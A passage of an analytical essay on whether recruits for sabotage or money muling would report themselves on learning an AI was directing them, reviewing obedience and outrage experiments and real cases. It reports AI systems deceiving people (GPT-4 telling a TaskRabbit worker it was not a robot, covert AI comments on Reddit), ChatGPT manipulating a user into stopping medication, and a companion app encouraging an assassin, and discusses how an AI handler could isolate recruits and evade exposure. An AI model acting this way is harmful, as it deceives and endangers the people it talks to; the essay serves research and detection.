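Advice to lie seems to have worked as an excuse, since people who read it rated over-reporting a die roll as more acceptable, whether a person or an AI had written it. A recruit who wants the money may also need little more than an excuse, which an AI can supply. But lying about a die roll costs a researcher only a pound or two, and the same excuse may not be enough for someone asked to set a fire.

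Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested obedience without offering participants an excuse. Their 977 American participants watched 20 coins vanish from a screen, one per second. They could press a button at any time and keep ten cents for each coin left, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus. Obeying the rule cost them at least $1.20, and breaking it hurt nobody and carried no penalty. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3 percent followed it, compared with 63.9 percent when another user of the recruitment site had set it. If the two groups were about equal in size, the experiment could have missed a real gap of up to about six percentage points, but probably not a much larger one.

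Polish psychologists have tried the same comparison with robots. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's place for half of their 40 participants. Science in Poland, a news site, reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator. The other two in each group refused at the seventh button or later. Groups this small can't rule out a fairly large difference. If only 14 people had obeyed the robot and 18 the human, that gap could easily have been due to chance.

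The same group's later work did find a gap in obedience. According to their university, SWPS, 63 percent of participants obeyed a robot supervising a tedious task, compared with 75 percent who obeyed a person. Those under the robot also worked more slowly and less effectively. This is disobedience out of boredom, which gives people no reason to go to the police.

None of these experiments let people find out an AI's purpose partway through. A 2025 experiment by Livingston and other researchers, described by Suri and colleagues, came closer. Participants played a trust game, in which one player hands over money in the hope that the other will return a share of it. They gave ChatGPT 54 percent of their stake on average. After learning that someone had instructed it to act selfishly, they still gave it 41 percent, about three quarters as much. However, the stakes were small, and nobody had mistaken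 ChatGPT for a human.

### Anger at what an algorithm does

Most of the experimental evidence suggests that a recruit would be less outraged by a machine than by a human handler. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) presents eight studies on a company that hires almost no women. In one version, a personnel specialist had rated women's applications lower, and in the other an algorithm had.

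In the main comparison, 770 people rated their anger, outrage and disgust from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm, a moderate difference of 0.42 standard deviations, and many people were just as angry with the algorithm. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the human version would be angrier than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version about 62 percent of the time.

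The researchers first tested 240 people, found no significant difference, and then enlarged the sample to about 800. Adding participants after seeing the result makes a false positive more likely. But they registered the extension in advance, the result remained significant after a statistical correction, and five more studies found less outrage at the algorithm. The effect in those studies ranged from 0.26 standard deviations, in a broadly representative British sample of 1,503, to 0.80 in a sample of 122. The British figure is probably the best estimate of the effect's usual size.

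People were less angry because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced. In a further study, Bigman and colleagues told some participants who the software's programmers were, and participants' outrage, rated from 1 to 7, changed accordingly.

| Who discriminated | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| A human personnel specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known for treating women badly | 5.83 |
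| An algorithm, with nothing said about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company run by women, with equal pay | 4.96 |

Participants who knew that the programmers were sexist were as angry as they were with a human. This finding probably matters more for recruits than the average difference does. A recruit who learns that an AI run by the FSB has been giving him orders can still be angry with the FSB, and may care little how it wrote its messages. If he learns that nobody is directing the AI, he has no obvious target for his anger.

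In another study, participants read either that the algorithm developed tastes and opinions like a person or that it was a tool that calculated scores. They thought the humanlike version was more prejudiced, but they were no more outraged by it (51.8 against 52.1 out of 100). Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people angrier either. Norwegian technology workers who said they knew more about it tended to be less outraged by the algorithm, though that trend was borderline. People have had far more contact with AI since 2022, which might have reduced the anger further, but nobody seems to have repeated these studies.

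However, the participants were reading about strangers, and the algorithm hadn't lied to any of them. A recruit who discovers that his handler is an AI has two grievances, what it made him do and that it pretended to be a person. These studies measure something like the first grievance, and the second could easily be stronger.

### Paying to report an instruction

The experiment closest to a test of reporting is in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026). People told an agent, either a human or an AI, how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls, and a dishonest report could cost a charity money. Another 300 people then saw these instructions and could spend some of their own money to flag one, which transferred the instructor's gain to the charity.

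Observers were more likely to flag an instruction the worse it was, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI had received it. People gave AIs worse instructions than they gave humans, so observers flagged more of the instructions given to AIs, enough to cancel the extra harm.

In this experiment the AI takes orders, whereas an AI handler gives them. The observers also had nothing to hide, knew exactly what flagging would cost, and could be sure it would work. They were reporting other people's conduct, as Reeves's friend Paulauskas could, or a Ukrainian teenager who turns down an offer. A recruit who flags admits to a crime without knowing the consequences. The experiment supports only the modest idea that people decide whether to report mainly by looking at what someone asked for. If so, a recruit who already knows that his job is to burn down a warehouse might have little more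 reason to report it after learning that a machine assigned it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, also studied people who give orders to machines. In the first of their 13 experiments, 597 people reported ten die rolls for a few cents each. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they handed the job to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15 percent chose accuracy. A dial lets people get a dishonest result without asking for one in words.

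Participants in another of the experiments resembled recruits. The researchers gave 975 people written instructions from a stranger and paid them to comply. About half of those told to cheat as much as possible refused. Language models given the same instructions, including GPT-4, overwhelmingly obeyed. The human participants could not report the person who had instructed them, so refusing was the strongest reaction open to them.

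Researchers could fairly easily adapt that design into the missing experiment. They would send everyone the same instructions, let participants do some of the cheating, and then tell half of them that an AI had written the messages. Participants could press a button to report the instructor, but they would lose part of their earnings from cheating. The share who pressed it in each half would be a laboratory version of the self-report rate. Participants would have very little at stake compared with an arsonist, but a difference between the halves would still be the first direct evidence that discovering an AI affects whether people report themselves.

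A recruit considering confessing must also guess how others will treat someone who took orders from an AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 633 Americans judge people who had kept 100 points for themselves when they could have given 40 to a climate charity. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. On average, they spent 5.41 points when the person had acted without advice, 4.35 when the person had followed selfish advice from a human, and 4.33 when that advice came from an AI.

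The excuse "I was told to" reduced the punishment by a fifth, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. But the judges held people more responsible when they had followed an AI, which suggests that some judges thought those people should have known better. Advice is also much milder than a threat. The same researchers point out that the law often treats people who were coerced as less culpable, and that it is still unclear whether coercion by an AI would count. The exemption laws leave a similar gap for recruits whose sponsor is not a state.

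### Where the experiments conflict

| Experiment | What it measured | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanz and colleagues, 2023 | Following unethical instructions | More | Less |
| Leib and colleagues, 2023 | Average die roll reported after advice to lie | 4.59 | 4.60 |
| Grzyb and colleagues, 2023 | Giving every shock | 90% | 90% (robot) |
| SWPS University, later study | Obeying on a tedious task | 75% | 63% (robot) |
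| Suri and colleagues, 2026 | Following a costly, pointless rule | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Bigman and colleagues, 2022 | Outrage at discrimination, out of 100 | 73 | 61 |
| Leib and colleagues, 2025 | Points spent punishing those who followed selfish advice | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Purcell and colleagues, 2026 | Flagging an instruction sent to a human or an AI | Same | Same |

The studies conflict most clearly over obedience, and their dates don't seem to explain why. People who used chatbots every day in 2026 could have lost the reluctance that Lanz and colleagues found. But participants in the die-roll paper already cheated as much on an AI's advice as on a person's, and the journal received that paper in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

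A likelier explanation is what the instructions asked for. In the experiments by Lanz and colleagues, a boss gave unethical instructions. In the die-roll experiment, following the advice earned the reader money, and in the coin experiment the rule harmed nobody. People may be willing to take a pointless rule or a welcome excuse from anyone, but care more about who gives the order when they have to do wrong on someone else's behalf. A recruit's orders are both harmful and well paid, so it isn't obvious which participants he would behave like.

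The results on anger and on punishment conflict less than they appear to, because Bigman and colleagues asked people how they felt about what the algorithm did, while people in the punishment experiment judged a human who had chosen to follow an algorithm's suggestion. Selfish behavior by a human apparently annoys people about equally whether an algorithm or a person suggested it.

### The covert AI on a Reddit forum

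Outside the laboratory, the best-known case of people discovering that they had mistaken an AI for humans happened on Reddit. In the forum Change My View, which has about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that looked like ordinary members'. The accounts' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

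According to a draft of the researchers' paper, no users said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, and the moderators told everyone else on 26 April 2025.

Users were angry, mostly at the researchers and their university. By then the moderators had filed an ethics complaint with the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project's value. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

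This reaction was much stronger than the hiring studies would suggest. The users had a personal grievance, since many had talked about painful subjects with someone who didn't exist. They also had people to blame, and Bigman and colleagues found that anger at an algorithm matches anger at a person when there are humans to blame. A recruit who learned that an intelligence service had built his handler would have both a personal grievance and people to blame.

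The case is weaker evidence about reporting. The complaint came from a few volunteers who ran the forum, had written proof from the researchers and had done nothing wrong themselves. Nobody knows how many of the users who had argued with the AI accounts complained to anyone beyond the forum. The users only had to express outrage in a thread where thousands of others were doing the same. Their position was like that of Kathryn, the British mule who rang the fraud helpline as a victim, and very different from that of an arsonist. No user had found out alone, and the forum might never have known if the researchers had said nothing.

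### People who know and carry on

Some people take direction from an AI that has never hidden what it is, so they have no later discovery to react to. The coin experiment may help explain why they follow it. Suri and colleagues asked participants how close they felt to whoever had set the rule. Those who felt closer were more inclined to follow the rule when they thought others followed it or approved of doing so, and this was equally true whether ChatGPT or a person had set it. The researchers didn't try to create closeness, so they can't say that it caused the obedience, but a handler who writes every day for months would have far more opportunity to build it than they had with a line of instructions on a screen.

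Users of Replika, an AI companion app, know they are talking to software. Yet when its maker stopped the companions from engaging in erotic conversation in February 2023, many users described something like bereavement, and moderators of a user forum posted suicide helpline numbers.

Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. When he told her he was an assassin, she replied that she was impressed, and when he wondered whether he could reach his target, she encouraged him. A court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. Chail knew that he had created Sarai in an app, but this didn't make him doubt her approval. The plan was his own, so Sarai didn't recruit him. He was also psychotic by the time of the attack and believed Sarai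 was an angel whom he would join after death, so his case is a poor guide to how others would behave.

In June 2025, The New York Times reported a case closer to that of an AI handler, although nobody was using the AI as one. Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had been asking ChatGPT whether reality was a simulation. It told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and see other people as little as possible, and he did. When he began to suspect that it was lying, he confronted it. ChatGPT said it had lied to and manipulated him, and suggested that he expose it to OpenAI and to journalists.

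Torres did contact both. He is a rare example of someone who followed an AI's instructions, learned they were harmful, and told others. But he did so on the AI's advice, and he kept talking to it. He had come to believe that it was conscious and that he had to protect its newfound morality.

He doesn't fit the definition of a self-report, because he had committed no crime for the AI and complained to a company and the press. He had also always known it was an AI, and discovered only that it had deceived him. A lonely recruit could discover the AI and the deception in either order, and the case suggests that a recruit who is attached to the AI may get over both discoveries. Attachment would add to the shame and fear that keep many British mules silent. It can have this effect without any AI, as with the romance-fraud victim who kept moving money after the bank's warning.

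### A worker hired by an AI

In the best-known case of an AI engaging a stranger for a task, the stranger apparently never found out. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* describes a test in which an OpenAI model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites, by claiming to be visually impaired. The model was GPT-4, in safety tests before its release in March 2023, and the person was a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

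The worker was suspicious and, according to OpenAI's account, asked half jokingly whether the customer was a robot. The model denied it and claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker sent the solution. The published accounts end there, without mentioning whether anyone told the worker afterwards. The worker had guessed right, but only the customer could confirm it, and a denial and an excuse were enough to settle the doubt. A recruit who asks his handler the same question has no better way of checking, and his pay may depend on believing the reply.

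## What the cases show together, and what an AI handler would change

Nobody has yet documented a saboteur or money mule whose handler was an AI, so any estimate of what an AI handler would change has to start from how recruits behave towards human handlers.

| Case | What recruits believed | How they found out | Was reporting safe? | Known self-reports | Best denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
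| Lublin network | Odd jobs, cameras for a shop | Tasks grew more serious | Hardly, once the work was done | 0 | 16 defendants, plus a dozen or so never identified |
| Latvian chain | Work for criminals | Mostly unclear | Unclear | 0 | 4 named recruits, plus an unknown number who quit |
| Pavan in Warsaw | That he worked for the FSB | Knew from the start | No, 20 months in prison | 1 | Unknown |
| Anna in Vilnius | She was doing a favour | Her handler's profile picture | Apparently, no charge reported | 1 | Unknown |
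| Leyton arson | A paid job against a "bad person" | Earl's messages, news reports | No | 0 | 4 who knew before arrest |
| Ukraine | Quick money, a game, work for the SBU | Often on arrest | Only before acting | 0 clear, 1 possible | Over 800 arrested or identified, share who knew unknown |
| Russian arsonists | They were helping the FSB or police | Mostly from the arresting officers | No | 0 | 1 or 2 who knew while free, in 187 attacks |
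| British money mules | A job or a favour | Broken promises, banks, a survey | Partly, bank account at risk | 4 | 9 interviewed, 6 of whom had clearly found out |
| Lithuanian KGB informers | They knew whom they served | Nothing to discover | Yes, for six months | 1,589 | 4,000 to 6,000 |

The fourth person in the Leyton row is Ugnius Asmena, who waited in the car. According to The Independent's *Wagner Group arson accused ‘scared’ by news of ‘Russian terrorism’, court told* (2025), he told jurors that he found out about the fire through Google, and three or four weeks later read an article about Russian terrorism. He said he realised he had been there and got scared. When police arrested him in August, he said he had spent that evening with his mother and had never been in the car. His account deserves some suspicion because he was trying to explain these lies to a jury, which went on to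 convict him. If it is true, he kept quiet for more than three months after becoming alarmed, then lied to police.

The total number of agents is least certain for Lithuania. The historian Kristina Burinskaitė told LRT that the KGB listed 5,000 to 6,000 people as agents at any one time and about 100,000 over the whole occupation. The Lithuania Tribune's *Commission chair urges formal end to lustration process in Lithuania* gives about 118,000, based on surviving KGB documents. The 1,589 confessions are 1.3 percent of that total, far below the third or so that the official estimates suggest, but the large totals include many people who had died or left by 2000. Burinskaitė adds that some people on the lists may never have done anything for the KGB.

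Ukraine's figures for children are nearly as hard to interpret. *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage* quotes the National Police as saying children committed more than 600 crimes for Russian services in one year. Yet by July 2025 the police had counted only 65 acts of sabotage by minors since January. The larger figure may count each charge separately.

### Where the cases agree and where they differ

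Seven people in these cases came forward before the authorities contacted them: Pavan, Anna, the mules Linda, Josh, Kathryn and Leanne, and Dmitry Psoma, the Russian courier who found 400,000 roubles in a parcel. None of them had burned anything. Anna had moved a bag, Pavan had set up a fake Instagram account, and Josh hadn't sent the money on. Selective publicity probably doesn't explain this, because minor cases are the easiest for the authorities to keep quiet, while an arsonist who walked into a police station would usually have ended up in court, where reporters could find him.

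Learning the sponsor's name seems to have mattered much less. Pavan had known for weeks that he worked for the FSB. Of the four in Leyton who learned about Wagner, Reeves and Mensah were willing to consider more work. Only Anna seems to have acted because of who she thought was behind the job, and she had fled the war she feared she was helping Russia fight.

Lithuania's informers already knew who they had worked for, yet a far greater proportion of them came forward than of any group of saboteurs. They had a deadline, a legal promise of secrecy and a former employer that no longer existed. The men in Leyton learned who was directing them but had no safe way to report it. Retired informers and young arsonists have too little in common for a clean comparison, but making reporting safe would probably lead to more reports than telling recruits who directs them.

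### What the numbers allow

Four of nine mules reported themselves, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that share is about 14 to 79 percent. If the true rate were below 14 percent, four or more of nine would report themselves less than 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were above 79 percent, four or fewer would be just as unlikely. For the six who had clearly found out, the interval is 22 to 96 percent.

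None of the sixteen recruits in Lublin reported. If each recruit reports with probability *r*, the chance of seeing no reports is (1 − *r*)^16, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 17 percent. That is the 95 percent upper bound on the reporting rate for recruits of that kind.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups. If mules and saboteurs were equally likely to report, and four of the 25 did so, all four would be mules only about one time in a hundred. But this calculation treats the two groups as random samples of all mules and all saboteurs, when in fact the nine mules volunteered for interviews and the ABW caught the sixteen saboteurs. A confidence interval would not account for that difference.

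The Lublin recruits were also a selected group. According to Miller and colleagues, people who answered the adverts soon saw that the jobs meant spreading pro-Russian propaganda for an anonymous employer, and only those willing to do it anyway got further work. Anyone with strong scruples had presumably left by then, so the sixteen were probably less inclined to report than the average person who answers such an advert.

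The 17 percent is also an upper bound on the share of all recruits who report, which is smaller than the share who report among those who found out who directed them. If only eight of the sixteen found out, the upper bound for the share of them who report is 31 percent. If the sixteen decided in about five groups of friends rather than individually, the upper bound for the share of all recruits who report is 45 percent.

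Counting tasks instead of people would make the figure look far more precise than it is. NGL.media estimates that the network completed at least 500 tasks, and treating each as a separate chance to go to the police gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent per task. But the tasks aren't independent, because a few dozen people at most did all of them, and someone who hasn't gone to the police after twenty leaflets is unlikely to go after one more.

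### Why a small rate matters in a large network

A sponsor needs every recruit to keep quiet, while the police may need only one to talk. If each of *n* recruits reports with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose that 30 percent of recruits learn who directs them and 10 percent of those report. Both values are illustrative, and the cases can't confirm them or rule them out. Then *p*, the chance that a given recruit reports, is 3 percent, and a network of 16 has about a 39 percent chance of at least one report. If recruits who found out were twice as likely to report, *p* would be 6 percent and the network's chance about 63 percent.

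| Recruits | Chance of a report if *p* = 3% | Chance if *p* = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 27% |
| 16 | 39% | 63% |
| 50 | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | over 99% |

Doubling the share of recruits who find out who directs them has the same effect on *p* as doubling the share of those recruits who then report. An AI handler could push the two shares in opposite directions. If recruits who found out were twice as likely to report, at 20 percent, but only 10 percent ever found out, *p* would fall to 2 percent, and the chance of at least one report from 16 recruits would fall from 39 to 28 percent.

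Real recruits don't decide independently. Members of the Lublin network brought in their friends, and in Leyton, Reeves and Mensah could each have sent the other to prison. Suppose *p* is 30 percent in one network in ten and zero in the rest. The average recruit still reports with probability 3 percent, but a network of 16 now has only a 10 percent chance of at least one member reporting. In the extreme case, where all the members of a network do the same thing, the chance is 3 percent whatever the network's size.

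Recruits can also all learn who directs them at the same time, as could have happened when the Polish government announced the first Lublin arrests while some members were still free. If there is a 30 percent chance that all 16 find out together, and each then reports with probability 10 percent, the chance that at least one reports is 81 percent if the news breaks and 24 percent overall. Even 24 percent may be too high if the news comes from an arrest, because the recruits may assume that the police already know everything.

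One report also exposes a whole network only if its members are connected. With 50 recruits and *p* at 3 percent, the sponsor loses an average of 39 recruits if one report exposes all of them, about seven if they work in ten separate groups of five, and one or two if each deals only with the handler. Human handlers can presumably keep up only so many conversations, which is one reason to use middlemen like Griķis, who know other people's names. An AI could write to all 50 recruits itself, and none of them would need to know that the others existed.

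Indrek Kannik, director of Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, told OCCRP that mass recruitment through social media has a low success rate but costs very little. An AI handler would probably lower the cost further, and a sponsor could use the savings to keep recruits apart. That would make the formula less useful to the police, because it helps them most when recruits know one another, pay one another or leave parcels for one another.

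### Would an AI handler raise or lower the rate?

Learning that an AI has been giving the orders would alarm many recruits, and alarm can lead to a report. Linda tried to reach her bank on the evening a survey question made her nervous. Asmena, by his own account, was also alarmed, but he lied. He had an arson to explain, while Linda had six days of translation work. Alarm about an AI would therefore probably bring forward more couriers and mules than arsonists.

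A recruit also shares no cause, friends or country with a machine. Vasily Kovacs carried a parcel because he felt he couldn't refuse his son's godfather, and the Russian pensioners believed they were serving their own state. Without such ties, it is easier to report the handler. Lanz and colleagues found that people follow unethical instructions less when a supervisor is an AI, which supports this. However, most saboteurs in Europe worked for money, and an AI can pay them as well as a human can.

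Recruits might also be less afraid of an AI handler. Ivans Tarabanovs thought his client was a gangster who would make trouble if the work didn't get done, and Pavan said FSB officers had threatened to kill him. An AI with no intelligence service behind it has no officers to send. But Griķis sent his client a copy of his passport, and an AI could ask for one too, then pay another recruit to visit the address. A recruit also can't tell from a chat whether there is a service behind the AI, so he would lose this fear only if he were convinced that the handler was a machine and that nobody controlled it.

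Other reactions, such as disbelief, would keep people quiet. Elena Degtereva's son and Zhanna Romanovskaya's boss told them that their supposed FSB officers were frauds, but both women set their fires anyway. A recruit who has spent months writing to what he thinks is a person may be just as hard to convince that it is an AI. The TaskRabbit worker who wondered whether he was dealing with a robot accepted a one-line denial.

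An operative's attachment to a handler could survive learning the truth about it. Eugene Torres kept talking to ChatGPT after it told him it had manipulated him, and a British victim of romance fraud kept moving money after the bank's warning. Shame might also be worse with an AI handler. Harry told nobody when he realised that a stranger on Snapchat had used him, and some people would find it more humiliating to have taken orders from a program, though no experiment has tested this.

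Some recruits would doubt there was a crime to report. The Ipsos poll found that many people don't recognise money muling as a crime even when humans run it. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less angry at an algorithm that discriminated than at a person who did, unless they knew the algorithm's makers were sexist. A recruit who can't see anyone behind the AI may therefore feel that nobody has wronged him. A court probably wouldn't agree, since the Leyton judge rejected the argument, reported by Gardham, that a chatbot had groomed Earl.

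The strongest reason to expect fewer reports is that many recruits would never find out who directs them. On Reddit, nobody said they suspected the AI comments, according to the researchers' draft paper, and people in the die-roll experiment did about as well as chance at guessing whether an AI had written their advice. Human handlers, by contrast, give themselves away. Anna's handler had a Russian flag on his profile, and Griķis's phoned him drunk and told him his life story. An AI can also write at any hour, which leaves recruits little time for doubt. One British mule told Jeffreson and colleagues that the recruiters replied so quickly that "there was no chance for me to sit back and think about things".

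An AI could give itself away in other ways, for instance by repeating a phrase to two recruits who know each other. It might also admit the truth when asked, as ChatGPT did to Torres, though a sponsor would be unlikely to choose a model that does this.

An AI handler would probably produce fewer reports per recruit, because the main reason to expect fewer applies to everyone the AI recruits. The reasons to expect more apply only to recruits who have learned the truth about their handler and believe it, and they are strongest for those with little to confess. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, and a single news story exposing one sponsor's AI could overturn this judgement by alerting all its recruits at once.

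### What a report is worth with no handler to arrest

Operatives' reports to police seldom lead to the handler, even when he is human. In the Leyton case, the Central Criminal Court judge said at sentencing that no Russian national had been "exposed to discovery or capture". Polish authorities had sixteen people in custody and still didn't know who Andrii was. Police would therefore lose less than one might expect if an AI replaced the human handler.

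An early report mainly gives investigators time. After Anna reported, Lithuanian police replaced the contents of the bag and waited for Bardadim to collect it. This would have worked just as well if an AI had been sending Warrior2Alpha's messages. In the Lublin case, an ABW investigator told Miller and colleagues that at least two recruits had agreed to carry out the derailment at a set time and place. The ABW never found the devices, and any of them could have told it where to look.

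Reporting quickly also preserves the chat. When one side deletes a message in a Telegram secret chat, it disappears for the other side too, so a suspicious handler can remotely delete a recruit's evidence. With an AI handler, the chat may be the only account of the conversation, and the wallet addresses and pick-up points in it would be as useful to investigators as those from a human handler.

How far investigators can trace the operation after that may depend on where the AI runs. If the sponsor uses a commercial service, the company may have payment details and logs of conversations with every other recruit, so one report could expose them all and undo the advantage of keeping them apart. If the sponsor runs a downloadable model on its own computer, there is no company to ask. Police could still take over the recruit's phone and continue the conversation, and an AI handling hundreds of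 people might not detect the change. Nobody has published a case in which police tried this.

A report is unlikely to stop the recruiting, because an AI handler can open a new account within minutes. A report may not reveal the sponsor either. In Latvia, two confessions didn't produce a document tying the client to the GRU.

### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers can't hire people to commit real crimes, but they can set up a small offence with a real victim. A good starting point is the experiment in which Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid 975 people to follow a stranger's instructions to cheat. Participants could take a paid online job checking receipts for a charity, with written rules and a manager who sends instructions by chat. After a few honest rounds, the manager would tell them to break a rule in a way that raises their pay and costs the charity money.

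The researchers would randomly assign a person or an AI as the manager at the start. Both would send the same messages, so the researchers would never have to lie about who wrote them. Participants would learn more only after they had cheated at least once.

| Group | What participants learn after cheating |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing new |
| Person with a sponsor | A person is managing them for other players, who profit when the charity loses |
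| AI with a sponsor | An AI is managing them for the same players |
| AI alone | An AI is managing them and chose the instruction itself |

They could then press a button that reports both the manager and their own cheating to an auditor. Pressing it would return the charity's money and cost them their bonus. Keeping quiet would carry a known risk of an audit and a larger loss, which is roughly the choice Evans faced. Comparing the human and AI managers with the same sponsor would show the effect of the machine, and comparing the two AI groups would show the effect of having someone to blame. A further version would test whether an exemption matters more than the discovery by letting half of each group keep their bonus if they reported in time.

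An experiment would need about 200 people who had cheated in each group to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between self-report rates of 10 and 20 percent. About half of the people in the earlier experiment refused when told to cheat as much as possible, so four groups would need about 1,600 participants in total, fewer than Lanz and colleagues had across their four experiments. Distinguishing 10 percent from 15 percent would take about 680 such people per group.

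The researchers should count people who quit without reporting separately from those who stay and say nothing. They should also ask everyone whether they believed what they learned about the manager, because otherwise people who didn't believe it would look like people who didn't care. Running the job over several weeks would give people time to form an attachment.

The British mule study gave its interviewees a support leaflet and a helpline, and warned them that the team might have to pass on information about a serious risk to life. A new study should do the same and exclude minors, but it should pay people directly, since the charity donations put some off. It should tell participants from the start that they will learn some facts only later, and let them leave with their basic pay.

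Linda's accidental discovery suggests an experiment with real mules. A support worker told Jeffreson and colleagues that awareness sessions frequently led people in the audience to recognise their own experiences. Banks could send a large random sample of customers a notice that describes money muling and gives a confidential number to call. Half the notices would include one more sentence, saying that the "employer" may be a computer program. Both versions would warn customers, and the banks would count the calls each version drew from customers they hadn't already flagged.

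Ipsos emailed 150,000 people, and only Linda is known to have come forward as a result. At that rate, detecting a doubling in how many people come forward would take about three and a half million customers for each version of the notice, though one case is a weak basis for planning.

Neither experiment would show how many saboteurs turn themselves in, because laboratory participants don't risk prison and mules rarely do. To find out, Ukrainian police could record for each solved case whether the suspect contacted them first and what he knew at the time. According to Ukrinform, the police solved 57 of the 61 cases of terrorism and sabotage they registered in 2025, so their files would miss few of the recruits who didn't come forward.
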